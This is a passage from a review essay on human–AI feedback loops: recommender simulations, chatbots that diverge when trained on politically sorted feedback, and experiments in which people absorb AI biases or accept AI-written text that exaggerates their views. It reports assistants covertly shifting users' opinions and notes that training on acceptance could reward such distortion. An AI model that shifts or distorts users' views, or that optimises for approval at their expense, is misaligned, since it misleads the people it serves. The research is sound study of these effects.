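The team then followed each adoption rate over time, and individual variety fell steadily at every one. Both findings can hold. Suppose, for illustration, that the Gini coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.7 at a low adoption rate and from 0.4 to 0.6 at a high one. Choices have narrowed equally in both cases, but someone who sees only the end states, 0.7 and 0.6, will conclude that suggestions widened people's choices.

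| | Higher adoption rates, compared after 24 months | Passing months at a fixed adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of one person's choices | Mostly slightly greater on Amazon, much greater on Last.fm | Falls on both |
| Concentration of everyone's choices | Generally higher on Amazon, little changed on Last.fm | Rises on both, more and more slowly |
| Overlap between two people's choices | More than doubles on Amazon with three recommenders; rises by at most 15% on Last.fm | Rises on Amazon, almost flat on Last.fm |

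Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent widening "illusory" and attribute the decline to the feedback loop between users and recommender. Their results probably do not support this attribution. They report the decline at all adoption rates, and they tested a rate of zero, at which nobody follows the recommender, so something else must cause at least part of it. One candidate is the rule for independent choices, which favours popular or familiar items, so that habits reinforce themselves without any recommender.

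The measure could also create the appearance of narrowing, because it covers a person's whole history, which gets longer every month. Suppose a listener plays her favourite artist six times a month and tries four new artists once each. After one month her Gini coefficient is 0.4. After a year she has played the favourite 72 times and 48 new artists once each, and the coefficient is 0.58. By this measure her listening has narrowed, although her habits have not changed.

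Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing different adoption rates in the same month. In that comparison, higher adoption mostly goes with more individual variety, both at the start and at the end. Within this simulation, suggestions therefore made people's choices somewhat more varied than they would have been without them. That may only mean that the artificial users are very habit-bound when left alone. More variety also need not mean that users discovered anything new. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, artists gained almost no new listeners, and listening became more even because people spread their plays over artists they already knew. The concentration of sales on Amazon is better evidence of a recommender's effect, because it comes from comparing populations that differ only in their adoption rate.

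### Separate audiences and diverging models

In all these simulations, one recommender learns from all users. But people with political questions can choose among several chatbots, and if each company trains on feedback from its own users, the chatbots may diverge. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a spiral in which people with different politics choose different models, each model learns from its own audience, and the resulting differences affect which model people choose next.

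To test the learning step, researchers trained two copies of the same language model on synthetic feedback about 500 questions from American opinion surveys. One copy's audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's was the reverse. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and 50 synthetic users judged them. Each user preferred the answer with the most support in their party and rejected the one with the least. The training made preferred answers more likely.

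The team then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. Averaged over five runs per model, the two copies chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. The team did not train two copies on the same audience for comparison, so some of this difference could be random variation in training. But in all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The Qwen copies also disagreed on about 40% of questions in policy areas that the team had left out of training.

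The conditions were deliberately strong. With gentler training, the copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. The synthetic users also exaggerate party differences. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans prefer answer A to answer B. In a real audience that is 90% Democratic, 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58% of people prefer A, and in the reverse audience 42% do. In the synthetic feedback, every Democrat prefers A and every Republican prefers B, so the figures are 90% and 10%. A gap of 16 points has become one of 80. (The exaggeration is smaller on questions where the parties are further apart, and the team chose its training questions for their large gaps.)

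If models diverge because they receive separate feedback, mixing that feedback should keep them more similar. A test of this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced some of each copy's audience with synthetic users drawn from the whole population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Unseen questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
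| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each row comes from a single run, so the exact figures could easily change, but a steady fall across five conditions is unlikely to be an accident. Under full pooling, the two copies still learned from separate samples of the same population, so the remaining 3.8% is roughly the disagreement that arises by chance.

Törnberg and colleagues closed the loop with a simulation of 5,000 users and four models, all with political positions between −1 (left) and +1 (right). The users' positions cluster around −0.4 and +0.4 and never change, while the models start close to the centre. In each round, users tend to choose a model near their own position, and each model then moves:

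next position = position + 0.05 × (audience average − position) − 0.01 × position

The middle term pulls a model towards its users, and the last term pulls it back to the centre. A model at 0.05 whose audience averages 0.20 moves to 0.057. It then attracts slightly more right-leaning users, which raises the average it learns from next. Over 100 rounds the models spread apart, largely keeping their random starting order. Most of the divergence disappeared when the team shuffled the feedback, so that people chose as before but each model learned from a random mixture of users.

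Whether the spiral starts depends on how much politics matters to people when they choose a model. Call this sensitivity s. While the models are still close together, the equations imply that a model's audience leans about 0.41 × s times as far as the model itself differs from the average model (0.41 is the users' average distance from the centre). A small difference therefore grows only if

0.05 × (0.41 × s − 1) > 0.01,

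which requires s to be above roughly 2.9. The main simulation uses 4.

That value comes from an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among AI systems and were paid for accurate answers. Democrats' and Republicans' choices differed by 19.9 percentage points. This gap implies a sensitivity of about 4 if people perceive the models as politically very close, but only about 2 if they perceive them as twice as far apart. At a sensitivity of 2, the differences fade. The team likewise found that plausible settings fall on both sides of the threshold. No one has tested whether people would notice the difference between the two trained copies and choose accordingly.

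Other work predicts that people will become more alike. In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, everyone converges on one belief, and *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes how a shared language model can reduce the variety of people's writing. These predictions differ from the spiral mainly because they assume a single model that learns from and answers everybody. Full pooling creates much the same conditions across several models, so a remedy for fragmentation could increase uniformity. Personalised models can preserve differences between writers, according to *Linguistic Monoculture*.

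Users of the same chatbot could grow more alike while the audiences of different chatbots grow apart, so both predictions could come true. The simulation by Törnberg and colleagues cannot show users growing more alike, because its users never change their minds. A single model can also divide its users. In an exploratory test with one run, the team trained Mistral on feedback that identified each user's party, and the model gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions.

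### What the artificial users assume

Winecoff and colleagues compare simulations to laboratory experiments. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which bears little resemblance to a real city but shows that a single preference about neighbours would be enough to divide a neighbourhood. Similarly, the political simulation shows that sorting and feedback could make models diverge, but it can't establish that this is happening or how fast.

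A simulation's assumptions about users can also largely determine its results. In the simulations by Mansoury and colleagues and by Holzleitner and colleagues, every new record comes from the recommender's list, so the adoption rate is effectively 100%. Holzleitner and colleagues' simulated users pick at random from 30 suggestions and rate their choice about 4 out of 5, so the system never receives negative feedback. On Amazon, Barlacchi and colleagues generally found less concentration at lower adoption rates, so simulations with full adoption probably overstate concentration for shops whose customers often choose for themselves.

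Researchers can simulate users with a language model instead of writing a formula for their choices. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the purchase histories of about 24,000 Amazon customers and had it act as each of them. In each of 15 rounds, every simulated shopper picked one of five suggested products and the recommender was retrained. Suggestions became more concentrated on popular products under all four recommenders tested. With SASRec, the Gini coefficient for toys, a measure of this concentration, rose from 0.60 to 0.91. The two newer recommenders, which generate a code for each product step by step instead of scoring the whole catalogue, generally left shoppers less alike than the two older ones did.

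Yang and colleagues did not check their shoppers' choices against those of real customers, and they ran each setting once. They advise readers to trust the comparison between recommenders more than the size of the effects. Findings of homogenisation need particular caution because artificial shoppers may be more alike than real ones before they receive any recommendations. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had language models repeat policy choices that 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil had made. The models could recover the main political divisions but lost much of the variety in people's preferences.

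Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, argue that simulating a realistic user is at least as hard as building a good recommender. They suggest designing artificial users to test extreme cases instead. One could, for example, simulate a person who always takes the first suggestion and measure how narrow her recommendations become. This would show what the recommender can do, even if no real user behaves that way.

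Simulations also have to assume whether people's tastes change. Chaney and colleagues assumed that tastes stay fixed, so only their simulated users' behaviour could become more alike. Jiang and colleagues assumed that every exposure changes a person's interest, and their simulated users' interests became extreme. Simulating more rounds or larger catalogues cannot show which assumption is right. That requires experiments in which researchers show a model's suggestions to some people and not to others, then compare what the two groups think.

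## Experiments on whether people absorb a model's tendencies

People can follow a suggestion without changing their minds. A driver may take the road a navigation app recommends and still think another is faster. To find out whether a person has adopted a model's tendency, researchers have to measure judgements the person makes when no suggestion is shown. Several recent experiments have done this, with tasks ranging from reading faces to writing about the death penalty.

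### A slight lean towards sadness

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to the full loop. Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces were graded from entirely sad to entirely happy, so every array had a correct answer, and exactly half of the arrays were more sad. Participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. This bias was strongest in the first block of trials (57%) and then mostly faded (52%).

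Glickman and Sharot used these 5,000 answers to train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to classify the arrays. It called 65% of new arrays sad. The same network trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. The bias therefore came from the human answers, but the network made it five times as large.

To find out why, the researchers made two artificial sets of answers, each with 53% "sad". In one set, the answers were correct except for a few that the researchers had switched, and the network reproduced the lean at its original size of three points. In the other, the answers were random apart from the slight excess of "sad", and the network called every array sad. When the answers have nothing to do with the pictures, a network can do no better than always give the more common answer, which will be right 53% of the time. This rule of always suggesting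 the leading option turns a small lead into a total one. A network that reported a 53% chance of "sad", instead of picking an answer, would have passed the lean on without enlarging it. The real participants' answers fell between these two cases, since 63% of them were correct.

The trained network was right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people it learned from, but its mistakes were more one-sided. The published figures imply that out of 100 arrays, people mistook about 20 happy ones for sad and 17 sad ones for happy, while the network mistook about 24 happy ones for sad and 10 sad ones for happy. Someone who deferred to it completely would therefore make fewer mistakes but become more biased toward answering "sad". Glickman and Sharot accept that learning from such a system can be rational.

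Fifty new participants then judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them sad. They judged 300 more with the network. After each answer, they saw the network's and could change their own, which they did in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed. Their first answers are more telling, because they gave them before seeing the network's answer for that array. These were "sad" 56.3% of the time, rising from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. People working alone had instead gradually lost their lean toward "sad".

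Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once, which turned a lean of 3 points in the first group into an average of 6 in the last, and 11 by the end of the session. If they had retrained the network on the new answers and recruited another group, the lean might have grown again, as it does in the mathematical models whenever each round multiplies it by more than one. It could also have levelled off, since the network enlarged the lean because the answers were noisy, and people who had picked up a consistent habit from the network might have given less noisy answers.

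### What the label "AI" adds

People influence each other too, so Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. These people studied 100 arrays with the first group's answers, then judged ten new arrays each. They said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which is not reliably different from the first group's rate. Another group then worked with these answers instead of the network's. In two further versions, participants saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, or saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

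| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought gave them | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | A person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (could be chance) |

Whether participants immediately deferred to an answer depended mostly on whether it was labelled as an AI's. When they thought an AI had produced people's answers, they deferred to them almost as often as to the network's. But participants' own judgement shifted by only 2.5 points in the group that saw people's answers, compared with 6.4 points in the group that saw the network's. The adoption rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a person's own judgement has shifted.

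One reason for the difference is that the network's amplification gave participants a larger lean to absorb, about 15 points compared with 5 from the human stand-ins. Participants who believed they were working with an AI absorbed 42% of the network's lean and 52% of the human stand-ins'. Those who believed they were working with a person absorbed 25% and 18%, respectively. These shares are rough because each group had only 50 participants, but they suggest that the AI label about doubled the fraction people absorbed.

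The same kind of learning can also make people more accurate. In another of the experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were travelling to the right. They worked in turn with three preset programs, one always correct, one about 25 points too high on average, and one erratic but not consistently too high or too low. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the program's answer. With the skewed program, their estimates drifted upwards by about 2 points, and by 5 in a follow-up where 50 people worked with that program alone for longer. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The accurate program's answers gave participants feedback after every trial, and they seem to have treated the skewed program's answers as feedback too. They thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the skewed one, although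 the influence was equal by both of Glickman and Sharot's measures.

These programs were artificial, so the last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, unmodified. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants looked at six faces of different races and sexes and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing any generated images, and 38% of the time after a series of trials in which they saw three images for a second and a half. A control group that looked at abstract patterns went from 28% to 27%. It is harder to call 38% an error than it is to call a happy array judged sad an error, because the right answer depends on the country and on what "most likely" means when one has to pick a single face, though Glickman and Sharot point out that only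 44% of American financial managers are men of any race.

### Errors that outlast the advice

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested what happens once the AI is switched off. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half, if most were light. A simulated AI recommended a diagnosis for each sample. It was correct on 50 of the 60 samples but always wrong on those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

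In an experiment with 199 people, those without the AI misdiagnosed 6% of these samples, and those with it misdiagnosed 35%. After the AI was removed, its former users still misdiagnosed 18%, compared with 5% for the others. The former users also applied the AI's error to samples it had never advised on. When a sample has equal numbers of dark and light cells, the rule does not determine a diagnosis. On five such samples, former users chose the diagnosis that matched the AI's earlier mistake an average of 2.9 times, compared with 2.2 for people who had always worked alone.

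This may be because former users had learned a new criterion from the AI, or because they had stopped looking closely and needed time to start again. In another experiment, error rates among 98 people fell only from 37% to 33% when the AI was switched off, which supports the first explanation. The even-split samples also support it, because inattention alone would not bias people's judgments of doubtful cases towards the AI's particular mistake.

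Practicing without the AI first did not protect people from its mistakes. The error rate in a group of 99 people rose from 7% when they did the task alone to 37% once the AI began to advise them. In that experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the recommendations, and many of them followed the recommendations anyway.

### Opinions, where there is nothing to get right

Political opinions often have no ground truth, so a person who adopts a model's view may never have occasion to discover its influence, whereas someone who copies a wrong diagnosis can in principle find out. The forerunner of research on this is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to argue one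 side. People who wrote with the assistant favored its side more than those who wrote without it, both in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and in a survey afterwards.

Several members of that team took part in a larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran two experiments with 2,582 people and preregistered both, recording their plans in advance. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided. Others had an autocomplete tool, based on GPT-3.5, that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests, and they could press Tab to accept a suggestion. The rest read a list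 of the AI's arguments first, then wrote without the tool.

Afterwards everyone rated their opinion from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning "not sure". People who had used the tool were on average almost half a point closer to its position than people who had written unaided. That difference could come from everyone moving a little or from about half of them moving a full point, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes.

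The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the tool. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the tool influences people partly because they work the assistant's views into their own writing. Timing may also matter, since a suggestion appears just when the writer is looking for something to say, while a list read beforehand is easy to forget.

About 30% of the tool's users accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. They chose not to accept the text, so they may have differed from the unaided writers from the start. But people who refuse a one-sided assistant's text probably disagree with it more than average, which would tend to hide a shift. A company that looked only at its log of accepted suggestions would count these users as unaffected.

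In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task to establish where they had started. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The tool, now based on GPT-4, leaned left or right depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the tool continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who used the tool moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while people who wrote unaided did not.

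About three quarters of the participants who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the psychological cause of the shift in opinions. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or had the assistant's arguments freshest in mind when they answered the survey. The cause matters for the loop because an argument that is merely fresh in the mind will probably fade sooner than a revised opinion.

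### From forming ideas to judging them

The way people write with such a tool helps explain how it can influence those who reject its text. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant. The interviewer replayed each session and paused when a suggestion appeared, so participants could say what they had been thinking.

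Writers normally begin by searching their memory for something to say. In this study, a complete sentence appeared after they paused for one or two seconds, often before they had thought of anything. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant said. Instead of asking themselves what they thought about the topic, writers asked whether they agreed with the suggested sentence, which is a much easier test for an idea to pass. One participant who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media ended up writing about fake news and harassment because the suggestions on those subjects "weren't wrong". Writers then added their own examples and wording to the suggested ideas, which made the ideas feel like their own.

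A suggestion could still influence participants who rejected it. Some wrote a rebuttal, and so spent their essay on a topic the assistant had picked. One accepted a few suggestions that went against their own view, planning to delete them. They felt in control because they could refuse or edit anything, although they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds. From the pauses of unaided writers, Bhat and colleagues estimated that those writers would have seen suggestions for only 72 seconds, so reading and judging suggestions probably took up much of the time the assistant saved.

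The assistants also changed what people wrote about. The favourable one often suggested text about global connections and access to news, the critical one about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and each group's essays leaned toward its assistant's topics. The experiment assigned people to the two assistants at random, so a difference between the groups' essays must come from the assistants or from chance. Within each group, essays and suggestions would share some topics even without any influence on the writer, because the assistant continues what the writer has begun. Bhat and colleagues report that seeing suggestions on a topic predicted writing about it even after they accounted for text the writer had accepted directly.

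A suggestion reminded one writer of cyberbullying, and she then typed a paragraph about it herself. This is an example of the upstream influence that worries Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, although the influence came from a single session and nobody trained a model on the essays.

### Stereotypes strengthened and reversed

In the experiments so far, people mostly started without a strong lean in either direction, but many of the tendencies real models have match something people already believe. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) examined this situation in four experiments with 782 people. Participants saw photographs of strangers and chose the character traits that best fitted their first impression. An earlier study had rated how strongly people associate each trait with men or women, so Allan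 and colleagues could measure how stereotypical the choices were. Participants first chose alone, and their choices already leaned towards the stereotypes. They then saw new faces along with traits that an AI had supposedly recommended.

Recommendations that matched the stereotypes made the choices more stereotypical. Recommending typically male traits for women and typically female traits for men reversed the original pattern. A model's tendency can therefore push people away from a common prejudice as well as towards it.

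Allan and colleagues also conclude that challenging recommendations carry over less well than reinforcing ones. In their second experiment with bare traits, participants' choices showed 46% of the lean in reinforcing recommendations and 29% of the lean in challenging ones. But these figures measure where participants ended up, and everyone started on the stereotypical side. If the recommendations lean by 100 units, participants start 8 units towards the stereotype, and the advice moves them 38 units in whichever direction it points, they finish either 46 units towards the stereotype or 30 units away from it. This nearly matches the experimental results, even though both kinds of advice are equally persuasive in the example.

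Participants' choices about men's faces also fit the conclusion. They accepted recommendations that challenged stereotypes about men less often than those that reinforced them, while for women the type of recommendation made no difference. Participants' initial leanings may partly explain this too. Whatever the cause, a system that learns from acceptances would learn to make more stereotypical suggestions about men, because those were accepted more often.

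The way a system presents its advice can narrow the gap. Challenging advice was more persuasive when GPT-3.5 wrote short character descriptions around the recommended traits than when the traits appeared alone. The advice was on the screen during all of these measurements, so they show that people adopted the recommendations, but not whether anyone's view of men and women changed.

### Whether warnings help

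In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before the task that the assistant was biased compared with a balanced treatment of the topic, and told others immediately afterwards. Such messages should help if people absorb a tendency because they trust the system too much, and the researchers expected them to, but neither message reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, summarised the result as "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

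Warnings were more effective in the tissue task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three more experiments with this task. In one, some groups were told that the AI was right 80% of the time, and others that the same AI was wrong 20% of the time. In the other two, participants were given a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misdiagnosed the samples that the AI always got wrong.

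| Participants | Message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | None | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 198 online volunteers | None | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 243 online volunteers | None | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

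Warned participants made fewer errors in every comparison, but the differences were not always reliable. Among the students, the groups did not differ reliably after the AI was switched off. The general warning clearly worked with the 198 volunteers, but in the last experiment warned and unwarned users of the AI did not differ reliably in either phase. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped there, because once the AI was off, only the unwarned users did reliably worse than people who had never used it. This argument is weak because the difference between warned and unwarned users could be due to chance. In the first two experiments, warnings also made no reliable difference to how people classified the even-split samples.

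The results may be better here because a participant who distrusts the AI's diagnosis can look at the tissue again and see which colour predominates. A writer who distrusts an argument against fracking has nothing comparable to check. The argument may be a good one, so she would need to see the arguments that the assistant left out. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings may have to appear next to the suggestions, but her team has not yet tested this. Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that the first idea is his.

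### Rigged tools and short sessions

Researchers rigged most of these tools. The dot program was wrong by 25 points, the tissue AI failed on every sample of one kind, and the writing assistants had instructions to take a side. Bhat and colleagues defend this as a deliberate extreme that makes the process easier to see, and add that any assistant must favour some arguments and examples over others. This is a reasonable way to show that an effect exists, but it gives little idea of how large the effect would be with an ordinary assistant, whose leanings are weaker and may differ from one topic to the next.

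Some evidence comes from tools that nobody had deliberately biased, such as Stable Diffusion. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a paper on gender stereotypes in predictive text, cites another case, in which Indian authors who wrote with an AI system described Indian festivals and food in more generic or exoticised terms. That result concerns their writing, and people can adopt a style without adopting the outlook behind it.

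The participants were mostly paid volunteers from online panels, doing tasks with no consequences for anyone. The tissue experiments included no doctors, and one of the student groups had an average age of 18. Professionals know more and have more at stake, but this may not protect them from a model's influence. Vicente and Matute cite an earlier experiment in which skewed recommendations strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts decided to respond to a mental health emergency.

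The biggest gap in this research is how long the effects last. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured people's opinions weeks before giving them the assistant, but measured its effect right after the essay. Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that skewed advice can influence people "in the long term", but their participants worked with and then without the AI in a single session. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the effects they found last. According to *When Stereotypes GTG*, seeing examples that contradict a stereotype can change people's implicit attitudes briefly but seldom permanently, while weaker attitudes respond more readily to new information. An assistant might therefore have a more lasting effect on someone's opinion of fracking than on their mental image of a financial manager.

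Even a short-lived effect could matter for people who use an assistant every day, because the next suggestion may arrive before the effect of the last one has worn off. Repetition could also make people tired of the assistant or better at spotting its habits, as happened to a few of the writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed. The closest thing to evidence from daily work is a case study that Vicente and Matute (2026) describe, in which a group of clinicians who had repeatedly seen an AI model's predictions unintentionally began to make decisions differently. The researchers who reported the case believe that the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model used and had started to use them too.

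## Experiments on whether acceptance means approval

Writers accept suggestions for many reasons, some of which don't indicate approval, but a developer who trains on accepted suggestions treats every acceptance as approval. In interviews by Bhat and colleagues, one participant said suggestions were "more like a default". Another accepted sentences that "didn't contradict what I was going to say". A third read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant, and then started pressing Tab before reading the whole sentence.

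Acceptance means approval only if the person would still want the suggestion after learning its effects. To find out how often this is true, researchers have to measure the effects of accepted text and ask people what they think of those effects.

### Preferring a text while objecting to its effects

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave 1,501 UK adults three political propositions each, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the list or the writer's paragraph. The writers had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then say whether they would rather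 use it or their own to explain that opinion to someone.

Participants edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases and preferred their own in 16%. Convenience can't easily explain this, because they had already written their own paragraphs.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. Röttger and colleagues define distortion as the difference between readers' impressions of a writer from her own paragraph and from the AI-assisted version, which includes her edits. Their main analysis excludes cases where writers preferred their own text. With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. They also seemed more privileged, with the odds of readers placing them in a higher education bracket rising 5.3-fold and in a higher income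 bracket 4.4-fold.

Writers also seemed more alike. Those whose own paragraphs seemed least confident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than three. The distortion was smaller, but still present, when the AI worked from a finished paragraph.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions and found that AI assistance had made the impressions less accurate. This is evidence against the objection that the AI merely clarified what the writers had failed to get across, as it might for someone whose firm views look moderate because the writing is muddled.

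The team also asked writers how acceptable they would find various effects, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Effect of AI assistance | Change in readers' ratings | Writers' average tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Text seems more informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Text seems clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| Text seems more relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| Writer seems more politically extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

The largest effects tended to be the ones writers welcomed, but most writers did not want to seem more extreme, and they generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers perceived their emotions or background. They were objecting to these effects in the abstract, so a writer who dislikes the thought of sounding extreme may not mind a shift of four or five points.

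### Warnings, instructions and reward models

Writers might accept such a paragraph because they do not notice the distortion, or because they notice it but value the clarity more. To distinguish these explanations, Röttger and colleagues recruited 669 new writers and showed most of them a disclaimer, which they had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing. Depending on the group, the disclaimer stated that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, or both. No version reliably changed how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own.

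The researchers may go too far in concluding that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. A writer who knows that AI tends to exaggerate still can't tell whether it has exaggerated in a particular paragraph. The researchers needed about ten readers per paragraph to measure the effect.

With 769 more writers, they tried to fix the paragraphs instead. The AI worked only from lists of reasons, which had produced the most exaggeration in the main experiment, and it made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Adding 113 words of instructions to preserve the writer's stance reduced this to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

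Reward models worked better. These are programs trained to predict how people will rate something, so a developer can score outputs without asking anyone. Röttger and colleagues trained two on the ratings from their main experiment. One predicted how extreme an AI paragraph would seem, and the other used a writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme her own paragraph would seem. The AI wrote several candidates, and the system chose the one closest to the writer's predicted level, penalizing exaggeration more heavily than toning down.

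The intervention cut the exaggeration by more than half, to 3.4 points. It also made people less likely to prefer the AI's paragraph to their own: they did so in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without the intervention. The selected paragraphs lost about a quarter of the clarity and apparent confidence that the AI usually adds. Readers tend to see clear and confident writers as more extreme, so selecting against one of these qualities also removes some of the others.

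### What a developer would learn from the log

Suppose a company tests the ordinary system against the one with reward models and records only which paragraphs people prefer. Cursor's engineers describe a simplified reward equal to an output's acceptance rate minus 0.25. If preferring the AI's paragraph counts as acceptance, the reward is 0.34 for the ordinary system and 0.24 for the one with reward models, which distorts less. The company would keep the system that exaggerates more, although most writers object to exaggeration.

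This can happen even when writers choose rationally. Suppose a writer gives a paragraph 3 points for clarity and deducts 1 because it makes her sound extreme, for a total of 2. A rewrite that removes the exaggeration but is 1.5 points less clear scores only 1.5. She is right to choose the original, but training a model on her choice rewards everything in that paragraph, including the exaggeration she dislikes. A thumbs-up button like ChatGPT's has the same limitation because it collects one verdict on a whole answer.

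Edits could show which parts people dislike, but these writers left 77% of paragraphs untouched. Röttger and colleagues think the distortions most likely arose because developers train models to produce outputs that human raters favour, but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, further training on acceptance could increase the exaggeration until its harm to writers outweighs the clarity and confidence that come with it.

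### When disagreeing takes more work

People may also accept a suggestion because rejecting it is more trouble. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. The workers checked ten greenhouse gas figures, presented as having been extracted by an AI from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. One group only had to mark the figures they thought were wrong, while the other also had to type in the right ones.

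The group that had to supply corrections flagged fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones. It also rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. That difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took. The full results are more balanced than the paper's abstract, which presents the group's fewer flags and missed errors as a failure of oversight.

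The extra typing made people more likely to say yes but did not make them worse judges overall. Identical suggestions gained approval only because disagreeing took more effort, which matters for a feedback loop. In an autocomplete tool, accepting takes one keystroke and rejecting means writing the sentence oneself, so the same effect probably accounts for part of its acceptance rate.

Approval also depended on how visible a mistake was. Workers caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of figures that broke the task's definitions. If a developer settled each figure by majority vote, errors of definition would usually enter the training data as correct, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would make this more likely. Workers also rejected correct work, with 79% rejecting one figure that was correct for a technical reason.

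Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. More than half of the workers had not taken the survey about their attitudes, and this group performed much like those who liked AI. Beck and colleagues point out that developers would ordinarily recruit unsurveyed workers like these.

People seem to examine AI suggestions more closely when they reject them than when they accept them. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) analysed people's written justifications for accepting or rejecting AI suggestions. When the AI suggested an interpretation of results, people most often justified accepting it with a vague endorsement and rejecting it by pointing to a specific logical flaw.

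### Paid judges and unstable preferences

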